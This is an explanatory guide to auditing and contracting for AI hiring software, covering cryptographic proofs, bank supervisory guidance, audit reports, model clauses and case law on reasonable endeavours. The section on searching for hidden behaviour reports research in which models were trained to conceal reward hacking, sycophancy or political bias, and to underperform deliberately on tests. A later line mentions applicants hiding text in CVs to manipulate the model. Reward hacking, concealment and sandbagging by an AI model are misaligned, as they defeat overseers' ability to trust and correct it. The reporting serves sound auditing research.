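The vendor can disclose its own scoring model in full, which takes one page for a twelve-item scorecard. It has only black-box access to the language model, so an auditor who needs deeper access has to get it from the model's developer.

### Proving the procedure without disclosing the rule

A rejected applicant may suspect that the vendor changed the rule after seeing the application. Publishing the scoring model would not rule this out, since the vendor could publish one model and use another. Kroll and colleagues argue that disclosing code is often neither necessary nor sufficient, and propose two cryptographic tools for showing that a decision-maker applied the same rule to everyone.

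A *commitment* is the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. The vendor computes a short code from a file and publishes the code. Nobody can work out the file from the code, and the vendor cannot later produce a different file that matches it. A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. The vendor could combine them as follows:

1. Before the vacancy opens, it publishes a commitment to version 2.3 of the scoring model.
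2. For each applicant, it publishes one commitment to the data it used and another to the resulting score.
3. It publishes a proof that the committed model, applied to the committed data, gives the committed score.
4. If a court later orders disclosure, the vendor opens the envelopes and the court checks that the files match.

The vendor could also prove some properties of the rule, for example that an applicant's score would have been the same if the application had listed the opposite sex. Kroll and colleagues call the basic guarantee procedural regularity, and stress that it does not make the rule a good one. A model that marks down everyone who lives far from the warehouse would still meet this guarantee.

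The proof also covers only the data that the vendor committed to. If the software misread a licence, the vendor could prove that it had correctly applied its rule to the wrong data.

The vendor could also abuse random choices by generating ten summaries of the same CV and keeping the one it prefers. To prevent this, the system should derive all random choices from one recorded starting number, which the vendor must not be free to pick. But a vendor that licenses its language model from another company may have no control over that number.

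Kroll and colleagues concede that their methods can be inefficient for some applications. Proving a computation with billions of parameters takes far more work than proving a sum of twelve items. Most vendors would find it more practical to publish the commitment to each version and let an auditor rerun a sample of scores in confidence.

### Searching for hidden behaviour

Researchers have also tested whether auditors can find a fault without being told what it is. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, or taking shortcuts to score well in training. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

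The teams succeeded without a full account of the model's computation. But four teams and one model are too few to show how much any kind of access helped. In another game from 2025, auditors had to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests, and black-box access was not enough.

Sheshadri and colleagues compared auditing tools more systematically. They trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as agreeing with users who are wrong or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They then trained the models not to confess. The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It audited each model 16 times with each tool. Each attempt ended with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour.

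The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0 per cent with the best tool. That tool used a second model to write many different openings, which the audited model continued as plain text, outside the chat format. Sheshadri and colleagues class it as a black-box tool because it does not look inside the model. However, many commercial interfaces accept only chat messages, so an auditor may need the developer's permission to use it.

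Tools that use the model's internals helped less. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average, while the best black-box tool reached 86.6 per cent. On models with the more effective training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone. One tool, which pushed the model's internal activity towards honesty, made models report faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these false reports.

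Internal access looked more useful in individual cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever specific legislation came up, and the agent noticed this in only 1 of 16 attempts using chat alone. When it also received a list of the features active inside the model, it succeeded in 8. Two of the black-box tools raised the number to 15, so internal access was not essential even here.

These results suggest that white-box access achieves little unless the auditor can interpret what it provides, not that it is useless. The agent often had the right evidence but misread it, which a specialist might not have done. The researchers had implanted the behaviours through narrow training, which may make them easier to find than faults that arise by accident.

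The detection rates also help an employer judge a clean result. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden fault and the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds 35.5 per cent of faults, a clean report lowers the chance of a fault from 10 to about 7 per cent. If it finds 58 per cent, the chance falls to between 4 and 5 per cent. An employer should therefore ask how often the auditor's method finds deliberately planted faults.

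### How bank supervisors treat models that a bank cannot inspect

Banks have long bought credit models whose code the vendor keeps secret. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued joint guidance on models. They told banks to require evidence from the vendor about the product's design and intended use, suitable test results, and a clear statement of its limitations (OCC, 2011). The bank then had to validate its own use of the product. If it couldn't see the code, it was to rely more on sensitivity analysis (changing an input and watching the output) and benchmarking (comparing the results with those of another model or dataset).

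An employer can copy much of this. Two experienced recruiters could rank 100 past applications without seeing the scores, and the employer could investigate the largest disagreements. The OCC warned that when a model and its benchmark differ, the benchmark may be wrong. It also told banks to analyse overrides. If recruiters often overrule the score, or if overruling it consistently gives better results, the model probably needs revision.

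The guidance also called for banks to compare the model's predictions with their own outcomes. An employer can make this comparison only for the people it hired, but it could interview a few randomly chosen applicants who scored below the cut-off. This would at least show whether recruiters agree with the low scores.

On 17 April 2026, the agencies replaced this guidance with new text, which the Federal Reserve published as *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. It accepts that a bank may not receive a vendor's code, data or methodology, but keeps the principle that the bank must manage the risk anyway. Sound practice still includes understanding the model's design, data and performance, and monitoring its results. The wording is softer than in the old text, which said what banks "should require" from vendors. The new text describes sound practice without setting enforceable standards,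 and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they may still act on unsafe practices or breaches of law. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". If a bank bought a loan product built like the hiring software, the guidance would cover the statistical score but not the language model's summary, so the bank would have to choose controls for the summary under its general risk management. The OCC bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), which announced the change, said the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems.

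Examiners are unlikely to ignore those systems in the meantime. OCC (2026) has a framework for examining banks' use of "Super Intelligence", including agents, with sections on vendor risk, testing and auditability. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that the umbrella group of state supervisors has published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79 per cent of American banks. A bank would be taking a considerable risk if it treated the exclusion in the April guidance as permission to leave its language models untested.

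### Relying on someone else's audit

Most employers cannot afford their own audit and will receive a summary of one that the vendor commissioned. Suppose the summary reads: "An independent firm tested version 2.2 on 4,000 applications for retail jobs and found no significant difference between men's and women's scores." Even if this is true, it offers little reassurance to an employer that uses version 2.3 to fill warehouse jobs and is worried about age bias.

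The employer should first compare the audit's scope with its own use, including the type of job, the languages, the groups and the cut-off. An audit of the language model's developer is even further removed from that use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes thorough outside audits of the companies that build the most capable models, covering misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms. The vendor could learn from such an audit whether the developer's safety claims are true, but it would learn little about how often the model leaves a forklift licence out of a summary.

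The version matters because a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks of a change, as Brundage and colleagues point out. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer apply. For the hiring software, a finding about scores should lapse when the software is retrained each January, while a finding about who may open the logs could last longer. The vendor can shorten the next audit by showing which components have not changed.

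The report should also disclose what access the auditor had, since Casper and colleagues argue that nobody can properly interpret the results otherwise. A finding of no bias means less if the vendor supplied the applications than if the auditor chose them. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels to make such differences visible. At the lowest, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company, while at the highest, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. The upper two levels are not yet feasible. No current audit of a leading developer can therefore assure an employer that the vendor could not have deceived the auditor.

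An auditor's independence is harder to judge from a report. The vendor normally chooses and pays the auditor, who may want to be hired again. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial relationships, using standard terms that stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors, and requiring waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. Several of the contributors work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in more auditing. However, these safeguards would restrict auditors as well as developers.

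Sometimes there is no outside auditor. Under the AI Act, providers show that a high-risk system complies either through internal control or through assessment by an outside organisation called a notified body. Hiring software goes through internal control, so the vendor's declaration of conformity rests on its own assessment, though the vendor is legally responsible for the declaration.

#### Confidential review

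Vendors often refuse an audit because they fear losing trade secrets. Casper and colleagues describe three kinds of protection, which the parties can combine:

- *Technical.* The auditor runs analyses on the model through a special interface, while the parameters stay on the developer's servers. In one version, the auditor writes the tests using a mock model and mock data, and the developer then runs them on the real ones.
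- *Physical.* The auditor works in a secure room at the developer's premises. International inspectors already visit nuclear facilities in a similar way.
- *Legal.* The auditor signs a confidentiality agreement, accepts rules on conflicts of interest and answers for any leak, as financial auditors do.

The technical route is the least mature. Some internal figures would let an auditor reconstruct the model's parameters, so a developer needs a way to contest particular requests. For the hiring vendor's scoring model, a room, a laptop and a confidentiality agreement would probably be enough.

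The employer then receives the conclusions without the confidential details. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted report and giving the full one to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. The redacted report can reasonably omit the weights of the twelve items and the applicants' data. It should include the model version, the auditor's access, the number and type of tests, and every kind of failure found, because none of these would help a competitor copy the model.

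An employer that plans to rely on the report should get a copy when it buys the software, ideally under an audit clause in the contract. The applicants suing Workday asked for its bias tests only after the dispute had begun, and did not get them.

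## Word the duty in the contract

The employer can insist on an audit report, a log or a usable manual only if the law or its contract with the vendor entitles it to one. The law has gaps in Colorado, for instance, where no provision clearly obliges the vendor to supply the factors behind an individual score, and in Europe, where the rules on high-risk systems don't start until December 2027. A contract can fill both gaps from the day the parties sign it.

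Several organisations have published model clauses that the parties can copy. Most of these clauses cover the right subjects but leave the parties to do the hardest part, specifying exactly what the supplier must hand over.

### The European clauses for public buyers

Public bodies in the EU can attach ready-made clauses to the contract when they buy a high-risk AI system. *Proposal for standard contractual clauses for the procurement of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Naves, 2023) is an early version, drafted while the AI Act was still under negotiation and based on clauses the City of Amsterdam wrote in 2018. That version required the supplier to make the system transparent enough for the buyer to "reasonably understand the system's functioning". Under the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), the buyer must instead be able to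 interpret the system's output and use it appropriately, as in the final text of the Act.

The newer duty is narrower but much easier to test, because the hiring vendor and the employer can check in an afternoon whether recruiters know what a score of 62 means and when to disregard it. They could find it much harder to agree on whether anyone "reasonably understands" a language model.

The newer version is weaker on individual results. Naves's draft required the supplier to help the buyer explain how the system reached a particular result, at a minimum by identifying the key factors and the changes to the input that would have led to a different result. For applicant 4127, the supplier would have had to identify the missing forklift licence. The 2025 version makes the whole duty optional and drops the minimum contents, so a buyer who copies only the standard articles gets no express right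 to help with explaining a particular result.

A buyer who selects every option in Article 14 arguably gets too much. The supplier must provide all the information needed to explain how the system produced an output, including its source code, the data sets used to develop it and the reasons for choosing the model. The parties can agree elsewhere that the supplier keeps its data sets, but under a footnote, that agreement does not limit Article 14. The buyer may also pass the information on to affected people where they need it. Under these terms, a rejected applicant could receive the vendor's source code, although two sentences about the forklift licence would be more useful to them. The vendor also doesn't have the language model's training data, so it would be in breach as soon as the buyer asked for it.

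A public buyer would do better to select the first two paragraphs of Article 14, restore the minimum contents from 2023, and replace the third paragraph with a list of things the vendor holds.

The general transparency duty has a different weakness. The supplier must implement "at least" the measures in Annex E, but Annex E contains only an instruction to describe them. The annexes for human oversight and accuracy are just as empty. That is understandable in a template for every kind of system, but a buyer who signs with Annex E blank has only the words "sufficiently transparent" to rely on. For the hiring software, it could contain these entries:

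- The score screen shows how many points each item contributed.
- Each positive statement in a summary links to the lines of the application that support it.
- The software displays a warning when it has not read the whole application.
- The buyer's administrator can export the record of any score by application number.

### A customer's version and a supplier's version

The Society for Computers & Law's *Artificial Intelligence Contractual Clauses* (2023), written for contracts under English law, comes in two versions. One favours a customer who orders a customised system, and the other favours a supplier who sells a finished product.

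In the customer's version, the supplier must on request provide information that allows the customer to understand the logic behind an individual output and which features contributed most to the system's output. The first is meant as a local explanation and the second as a global one. The supplier's version has no clause on explainability. According to a note, suppliers may refuse this obligation, although regulation could require it.

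The customer's wording works well for a scorecard. For the language model's summary, no supplier can provide "the logic behind an individual output" if that means the computation, and the duty is nearly worthless if the model's own account of its reasons is enough to meet it. The phrase "contributed most" is also unclear for a complicated scoring model, because the main factor can change with the comparison group. A clause that uses the phrase should name the method and the group.

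The supplier has to provide all this "in accordance with Good Industry Practice". The drafters have left a placeholder for the definition of that term. They warn that the standard may be difficult to benchmark for AI suppliers and recommend adding specific requirements. The legal scholar Albert Sanchez-Graells has criticised benchmarks of this kind more sharply, calling them hollow as long as no industry practice exists. His criticism is fair for language models, because vendors offer citations, reasoning summaries and much else as explanations, and there is no agreement on what is adequate. It has less force for logs and version numbers, which software companies have kept for decades. A vendor that cannot identify which version produced a score falls below good practice, however the term is defined.

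In these clauses, the words "reasonable steps" apply to training and the user manual, not to explanations. An optional wording of the customer's version requires the supplier to take reasonable steps to train the customer. The supplier's version requires the supplier to take reasonable steps to keep the user manual up to date, but weakens that duty by defining "User Manual" in a way that leaves updates to the supplier's "sole discretion". The customer, meanwhile, must devote "reasonable time and patience" to understanding how to operate the system. An employer that signs this version therefore takes on most of the work of understanding the software.

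The customer's version handles missing records better. If the supplier fails to keep a record that the contract requires, the customer doesn't have to prove what the record would have settled; the supplier has to disprove it. This gives the supplier a reason to keep records even when they might show a mistake. The customer must still prove that the breach caused a loss.

#### Copying the AI Act into a contract

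A later set, the Society for Computers & Law's *EU AI Act Contractual Clauses* of October 2024, turns the Act's duties into contractual promises. One clause repeats most of Article 13 almost word for word. The employer can bring its own claim if that clause is breached, but the promise is as vague as Article 13.

The set also offers a short form, in which the vendor promises to comply with all the obligations that apply to it under the Act. The two forms would have had much the same effect if the high-risk rules had started in August 2026, as the drafters expected. The rules have since been postponed to December 2027. Until then, an employer with the short form may have no contractual right to a transparent system, because the relevant obligations do not yet apply to the vendor. The long form states the duty itself, so it binds the vendor from the day the contract starts.

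### Australia's template and an American toolkit

Australia's government has a template for buying AI as a cloud service, the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI Contract Template (Cloud version)*. It has separate clauses for finished products and for systems that the seller adapts or builds for the buyer. Both require that the buyer be able to understand the system and use it appropriately. Explaining individual outputs is optional for finished products (clause 39.3) but required for adapted systems (clause 45.3).

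The required explanation combines ideas from the two European sources. The seller must supply information on the logic behind an output and the features that contributed to it, a requirement worded almost the same as in the English customer's version. The template then lists further items that the buyer can demand, starting with the key factors and the input changes that would produce a different output. Those are the minimum contents that the EU dropped in 2025. The rest of the list includes error rates, the weightings of the most influential parameters and the source code. A buyer should choose from the list, since most of the later items would not help anyone answer an applicant.

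The template's benchmark is "best industry practice", with the option of adding ISO/IEC 42001. That standard covers how an organisation manages its AI, so it helps little in judging whether a particular explanation is good enough. The template is stronger on testing, because it lets the buyer make acceptance depend on a trial and end the contract if the system fails. That trial could include a comprehension test.

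Anyone who uses the template should check its cross-references. The buyer is supposed to delete the set of clauses it does not need, but some clauses for finished products refer to clauses in the other set. For example, the seller's duty to update the user instructions partly depends on clauses 46.4.2 and 46.4.3, which the buyer will have deleted.

In July 2026, the Intellectual Property Owners Association in the United States published *Customer Contracting Toolkit for B2B AI Services*, by Bridge, Costales and colleagues, for companies that buy AI services. The toolkit warns that a customer cannot fully explain decisions if the provider keeps the model opaque, yet none of its thirteen sections is devoted to explaining outputs. The section containing the warning is mostly about who owns the model's weights, which would do very little to help an employer explain a decision.

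The toolkit is much more useful on changes and measured performance. The provider must disclose which base model its product uses and notify the customer of material changes. The customer may stay on one model version for twelve months. The provider also guarantees maximum error rates for named tasks. Bridge and colleagues expect providers to object that accuracy is probabilistic, that the parties may dispute the measurements, and that results depend on the customer's data. They respond by promising statistical rates, fixing the method of measurement in advance and covering only measurable tasks. All three responses suit the hiring summaries. Although the vendor cannot promise that no summary will omit a licence, it can promise that no more than 5 per cent will do so in a specified test of 300 applications.

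| Model clauses | General duty | Explanation of one output | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naves | Buyer can reasonably understand how the system functions | Required: key factors and input changes | Annex E, blank |
| European Commission | Buyer can interpret and use the output | Optional | Annex E, blank |
| Society for Computers & Law, 2023, customer's version | Customer can understand and use the system | On request: logic and main features | Good Industry Practice, undefined |
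| Society for Computers & Law, 2023, supplier's version | None | None | None |
| Society for Computers & Law, 2024 | Deployer can interpret and use the output | No separate clause | The AI Act |
| Digital Transformation Agency, finished products | Buyer can understand and use the system | Optional | Best industry practice |
| Digital Transformation Agency, adapted systems | Same | Required: logic and contributing features | Best industry practice |
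| Bridge and colleagues | Disclosure of the base model and of changes | No separate section | Accuracy targets |

### Promise the simplest adequate system

The parties can avoid part of the problem by agreeing that the vendor will use the least complex system that does the job adequately. Rudin, who argued against explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions, proposed a similar rule that nobody should deploy a black box where an interpretable model performs equally well. She also suggested a weaker rule requiring companies that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable models were on the same task.

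The promise needs a number, because otherwise "adequate" is as vague as "reasonable". Suppose the vendor trains three models on the same hiring records and tests them on records it held back. The scorecard matches the recorded decisions in 79 per cent of cases, the additive model in 80.5 per cent and the boosted trees in 81 per cent. If the contract requires the simplest model within two percentage points of the best, the vendor must use the scorecard. With a margin of one point, it must use the additive model. The parties should choose the margin before they see the results, and should not make it too small, because with only 1,000 records held back, a difference of one point could easily be chance.

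A vendor that wants to use boosted trees could put little effort into the scorecard and then report that it performed badly. The employer can reduce this risk by asking an auditor to repeat the comparison. Complexity is also harder to rank than the example suggests, since a scorecard with three hundred items may be harder to follow than a small decision tree. The clause should therefore describe the preferred model, for example as one with no more than fifteen items whose points a recruiter can add up on paper.

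The simplest adequate system for the summaries may be one that extracts facts and inserts them into fixed templates. The vendor would have to justify free text by showing that recruiters work better with it.

This promise suits a system that the vendor builds or adapts for the customer. A vendor that sells one product to five hundred customers will not replace its model for one of them. An employer buying such a product can still ask for the comparison figures that Rudin's weaker rule calls for, and consider them when choosing a product.

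### What suppliers object to

Cost is a fair objection to a clause with no limits. Under the European Commission's clauses, the supplier must help at the buyer's "first request" and normally cannot charge extra for it. The Australian template lets the buyer choose between explanations on request and one for every output. Testing whether one item in a CV affected a summary means generating 40 summaries. That would add 200,000 summaries a year if done for all 5,000 applications, but 4,000 if done only for 100 applicants who object. Reporting the points a scorecard gave each item costs almost nothing, so the vendor can supply those every time and investigate summaries only on request.

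A vendor has good reason to keep its source code and training records secret, because a competitor could use them. Secrecy is a weak ground for refusing to explain an individual result, since a competitor could do little with the knowledge that one applicant lacked a licence. The twelve items and their points fall between these two cases. The employer needs them, and so does any recruiter who wants to check a score, but the employer can agree not to publish the full list.

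The *security* risk depends on who receives the information. Telling applicants that the software ignores everything after page ten does no harm, because they will just write shorter CVs. But an applicant who learns the exact instructions given to the language model could exploit them by hiding text in a CV. The vendor can reasonably show those instructions to an auditor and keep them out of letters to applicants.

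Suppliers also worry that customers will copy a model by sending it large numbers of queries. Even Bridge and colleagues, who write for customers, include a ban on attempts to derive a model's workings through "systematic or automated querying" or "adversarial probing". A court that read such a ban broadly could apply it to many of the checks an employer needs to make. Building a local surrogate, for instance, means having the model score many altered applications. An employer that accepts such a ban should add an exception for testing and explanation.

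### When the vendor promises more than its supplier does

The hiring vendor is an integrator, so it makes promises to the employer about a language model it does not control. It usually licenses that model on the developer's standard terms, which a small company can seldom change. Bridge and colleagues report that vendors typically seek broad disclaimers of accuracy and make the customer responsible for performance. Their sample wording for a provider in a strong position does not guarantee that the service will stay the same. If the hiring vendor accepts such terms from the developer and then signs a contract that favours the employer, it alone must keep any promise that the developer has not made to it.

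Suppose the vendor gives the employer the toolkit's right to stay on one model version for twelve months. After eight months, the developer announces that it will retire that version in 60 days. The vendor will then break its promise because it can't provide the version for the last two months. It may owe the employer damages and may be unable to recover anything from the developer.

The model clauses allocate this risk differently. The Australian template makes the seller fully responsible for the product, even if the buyer has approved the underlying model. The Society for Computers & Law expects an integrator to pass on the model provider's commitments and refuse anything beyond them. The integrator's position is understandable, but the employer has no contract with the developer. If the vendor answers only for what the developer has promised, the employer may have no recourse when the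 summaries are wrong.

The vendor can reasonably accept responsibility for everything it can test or control, including how often summaries leave out a licence, and exclude only what the developer alone knows. The table applies this to some common demands.

| What the employer wants | What the developer might give the vendor | What the vendor can promise |
|---|---|---|
| The same language model for a year | 60 days' notice before it retires a version | Immediate notice, and a comparison of the two versions before the switch |
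| The logic behind each summary | A summary of the model's reasoning, or nothing | Source lines, and tests of causes that the employer names |
| The training data | A general description | The same description, and the vendor's own test results on CVs |
| An audit of the whole system | Access through the API | An audit of the vendor's software, its logs and the language model's outputs |

In the 2024 English clauses, each party also warrants that its own suppliers have agreed in writing to provide the information, technical access and other help reasonably required to comply with the AI Act. A vendor that accepted a developer's standard terms should check whether they include this commitment before it gives the warranty. If they don't, it should disclose that to the employer and attach a list of what the developer does supply.

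### A clause for the hiring software

The clause below assumes that the vendor uses the twelve-item scorecard and licenses its language model. A lawyer would have to adapt it to the governing law and the rest of the contract, and the parties would have to write the schedules. The reasons for each part come after the clause.

> **1. Deliverables.** With each version of the software, the Vendor gives the Employer (a) instructions for use that contain the items in Schedule 1 and (b) its test results for the jobs, languages and groups in Schedule 2, with the number of cases in each. For each application, the software provides (c) a record of the score and the summary, (d) the points each item contributed, (e) any change listed in Schedule 3 that would have raised a failing score to the cut-off, and (f) the lines that support each positive statement in the summary.

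This part covers what Annex E leaves out. Both parties can check whether each item exists without discussing what "transparent" means. Schedule 3 limits the suggested changes to things an applicant could do. The employer can use the number of cases to judge how far to trust each test result.

> **2. Comprehension test.** Before the start date, twenty people who match the reader described in Schedule 4 answer the questions in that schedule, using only what the Vendor gives its customers. An assessor both parties accept marks the answers. If fewer than sixteen people answer a question correctly, the Vendor corrects the instructions or the software and repeats that question with new people. The Employer owes no licence fee until every question has met the threshold of sixteen. The Vendor also reports how many planted errors the readers caught and how many correct outputs they accepted.

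A complete manual can still be unreadable, and the test lets the parties settle that question without going to court. Delaying the fee gives the vendor a reason to fix problems quickly. The clause sets no pass mark for catching errors because that result depends heavily on the employer's staff and working conditions. The employer still needs the figures to decide how far it can rely on human review.

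> **3. Questions about an output.** Within two working days of a request, the Vendor helps the Employer interpret any record under part 1. Within ten working days, it tests whether a summary was affected by up to three items the Employer names, and reports how often the disputed statement appeared with and without each item. The first 50 tests each year are free. If the Vendor cannot produce a record this clause requires, it bears the burden of disproving what the Employer alleges the record would have shown.

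The deadlines leave the employer time to answer the applicant. In Colorado, the employer has 30 days after an adverse outcome to send its notice, and ten working days take up about half of that time. The vendor promises a test and its results instead of "the logic behind the output", so it can perform the duty even when the test finds no cause. The limit on free tests lets the vendor calculate a price. The last sentence adapts the English customer's clause on missing records.

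> **4. Changes.** The Vendor gives the Employer 60 days' notice before changing the scoring model, and lets the Employer keep the old version for 90 days after the change. If the developer of the language model announces a change, the Vendor informs the Employer within two working days. At least 15 days before either change takes effect, the Vendor supplies results for the old and new versions on the same applications, including the number of applicants who would cross the cut-off. The Vendor may install an urgent security fix immediately if it informs the Employer the same day.

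The vendor controls its scoring model, so it can promise a long notice period and the option to return to the previous version. It may be able to give only 15 days' notice of changes to the language model, which it does not control, because retesting its product uses up the rest of the developer's notice. An employer that needs longer should find this out before it signs, while it can still choose a vendor that runs an open-weight model and can keep a version indefinitely.

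> **5. Audit and testing.** Once a year, and after any serious incident, an independent auditor chosen by the Employer may inspect the scoring model, the logs, the Vendor's tests and its instructions to the language model, and may submit new applications. The auditor keeps these materials confidential. The auditor's report to the Employer states the version, the access given, the number and type of tests, and every kind of failure found. The Employer pays for the audit unless it reveals a material breach. The Employer and the auditor may also send the software altered or repeated applications to test or explain its behaviour, but not to build a competing product.

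The European clauses provide for a similar yearly audit, with the supplier's help and access to its staff and premises. They also let the buyer publish the conclusions, which a private vendor is likely to resist. Under this clause, the auditor keeps the vendor's secrets confidential, and the employer still learns what went wrong. Bridge and colleagues expect vendors to offer summary reports in place of audit rights. The clause therefore lists what the report must contain, so that the vendor can't supply only a certificate. The last sentence stops a ban on systematic queries from blocking ordinary testing.

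> **6. What the Vendor cannot explain.** Nobody can currently give a full account of how the language model computes a summary, and the Vendor does not promise one. The Vendor will not describe source lines, reasoning text or the model's answers about itself as such an account. This part does not excuse any failure to perform parts 1 to 5.

This protects the vendor from a claim that it concealed something nobody knows. It also protects the employer, who might otherwise repeat a plausible but false explanation to an applicant or a court. Without the last sentence, a vendor could blame the complexity of the language model for a missing log.

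> **7. Anything else.** In addition, the Vendor takes reasonable steps to help the Employer understand, use and question the software.

No list covers everything, because an applicant may ask about something neither party thought of, such as whether the software treats parental leave as a gap in employment. The 2023 English clauses likewise recommend measurable requirements, with general duties as supplementary protection. The phrase "in addition" prevents the vendor from arguing that reasonable effort is enough where an earlier part requires a specific result.

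## Judge whether the steps taken were reasonable

Eventually the employer will ask for something that no schedule lists, the vendor will refuse, and they will disagree about whether "reasonable steps" covered it. Courts have decided many such disputes, mostly in other industries. English and Australian contracts usually refer to reasonable or best "endeavours", and American ones to "efforts". The cases below concern a chemicals plant, an airport, a shipping contract, a merger and a gas supply, so they apply to hiring software only by analogy.

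### What the contract specifies

In *Rhodia International Holdings v Huntsman International* (2007), the High Court of England and Wales considered whether Huntsman, which had bought part of a chemicals site, had tried hard enough to take over the seller's energy contract. The sale agreement required Huntsman to use reasonable endeavours to get the energy supplier's consent, and to have a financially sound company in its group stand behind the energy contract if the supplier reasonably required it. The supplier asked for a guarantee because the subsidiary taking over the contract was new and had no published accounts. Huntsman sent financial information but never offered a guarantee, and the court found it in breach.

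The judge accepted that reasonable endeavours do not normally require a company to sacrifice its commercial interests. But if the contract names a step, the company must take it even against those interests. A hiring vendor whose contract specifies source lines for each summary therefore can't argue that its engineers had more profitable work to do.

The contract also limits what a party has to accept. In *RTI Ltd v MUR Shipping BV* (2024), the UK Supreme Court considered a clause that excused a shipowner from performing if reasonable endeavours could not overcome the obstacle. American sanctions on the customer's parent company threatened to delay the customer's payments, which were due in dollars. The customer offered to pay in euros and cover any loss, but the shipowner refused and suspended shipments. The court held unanimously that, unless the contract clearly said otherwise, reasonable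 endeavours did not require the shipowner to accept performance that differed from what the contract specified.

By the same reasoning, an employer entitled to one model version for twelve months could refuse a newer version offered after eight months. But it might recover less in damages if accepting the newer version would have avoided most of its loss.

Some promises are too vague to enforce. In *Jet2.com v Blackpool Airport* (English Court of Appeal, 2012), an airport had promised its best endeavours to promote an airline's low-cost services, and all reasonable endeavours to provide a cost base that would help the airline keep fares low. The majority enforced the first promise. According to Littleton Chambers' *Best Endeavours and Reasonable Endeavours*, Lord Justice Moore-Bick found the second "too opaque" to interpret with confidence, but did not need to decide whether it was binding.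 Lord Justice Lewison dissented and would have enforced neither promise, because he saw no objective criteria for deciding whether the airport had kept them.

A bare promise to help the employer "understand the software" is open to the same objection. Under the test summarised in Building Law Monthly's *Best endeavours*, such duties are usually enforceable unless their object is too vague or the parties have provided no criteria for judging the effort. The comprehension test in the previous section's clause supplies criteria. The clause's independent assessor also helps because, as Lewison noted, referring disputes to an expert or arbitrator can sometimes save an uncertain clause.

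### What the party could have done

The judge in *Rhodia* thought that an obligation to use reasonable endeavours probably requires a party to take only one reasonable course, while an obligation to use best endeavours probably requires it to take all of them. He added that "all reasonable endeavours" may well mean the same as "best endeavours", but a later High Court judge disagreed, according to SCL's *A Variety of Endeavours*.

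Delaware's courts, which decide many disputes between large American companies, interpret even moderate wording strictly. In *Williams v Energy Transfer*, a party to a merger had promised "commercially reasonable efforts" to obtain a required legal opinion and "reasonable best efforts" to complete the deal. The state's Supreme Court held that these words impose an affirmative obligation and that the trial court had read them too narrowly (A&O Shearman, 2017, *Delaware Supreme Court Determines “Reasonable Best Efforts” Provisions Impose Affirmative Obligations*). A company that makes such a promise must take all reasonable steps to solve problems with the deal, not merely avoid obstructing it.

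The difference matters when a vendor has several affordable ways to make a summary easier to check. The vendor could link statements to source lines, flag licences that the summary leaves out, or generate ten versions and compare them. In England, a vendor that promised reasonable endeavours might meet the duty by linking to source lines alone, but in Delaware it would need a good reason for not doing the other two.

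Even in England, the course a party chooses has to address the actual obstacle. The judge did not criticise the financial information Huntsman sent, most of it promptly, but the supplier also wanted security. Huntsman complained that the supplier never specified what kind of guarantee it wanted, and the judge said Huntsman should have found out.

A hiring vendor that licenses its language model is in a similar position, since it needs information from a company it does not control. It should ask the developer for error rates, retirement dates and reasoning text, and keep the replies. A clear refusal will usually end the duty to keep asking. But the judge in *Rhodia* did not accept the energy supplier's final letter as such a refusal, because Huntsman had never offered what the supplier wanted. A vendor that has only read the developer's standard terms has a weaker excuse than one that asked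 and was refused.

### Cost, and whose interests count

Blackpool Airport had accepted the airline's early and late flights for four years, then gave seven days' notice that it would stop. It argued that it need not open outside normal hours at a loss. As Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2012) explain in *Court of Appeal decision on best endeavours clause*, the majority held that how much weight a party may give its own interests depends on the contract. Flights outside normal hours were essential to the airline's business, so the parties could hardly have expected the airport to refuse them just because they lost money. The court saw merit in the argument that the airport could stop if the airline had no prospect of ever operating profitably.

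The Australian gas sellers in *Electricity Generation Corporation v Woodside Energy* (2014) had more freedom. They had promised to use reasonable endeavours to supply extra gas to an electricity company. After an explosion at another company's plant caused a shortage, they refused to supply the extra gas under the contract and offered the same quantity at the higher market price. The High Court of Australia held by a majority that they had not broken their promise. The contract expressly let them consider "all relevant commercial, economic and operational matters", and the court held that they did not have to sacrifice their business interests.

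A hiring vendor with the same words in its contract could decline to investigate a disputed summary, then offer to do it as a paid service. An employer that wants investigations included should delete those words or state in the contract how many free investigations it gets.

The trial judge in *Jet2.com* also considered how much control a party has over the result. The more control a party has, the harder it is to use its own interests as an excuse. The vendor decides what its software logs, so cost is a poor excuse for failing to log something. It has much less control over what the model's developer discloses.

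Past conduct may matter too. Lord Justice Longmore thought that a party wanting to change an established practice should have to justify it. On that view, a vendor that has explained individual scores for two years would need a reason to stop. Lord Justice Lewison objected that this came close to interpreting a contract by what the parties did after signing it, which English law does not allow. An employer should therefore not rely on this argument.

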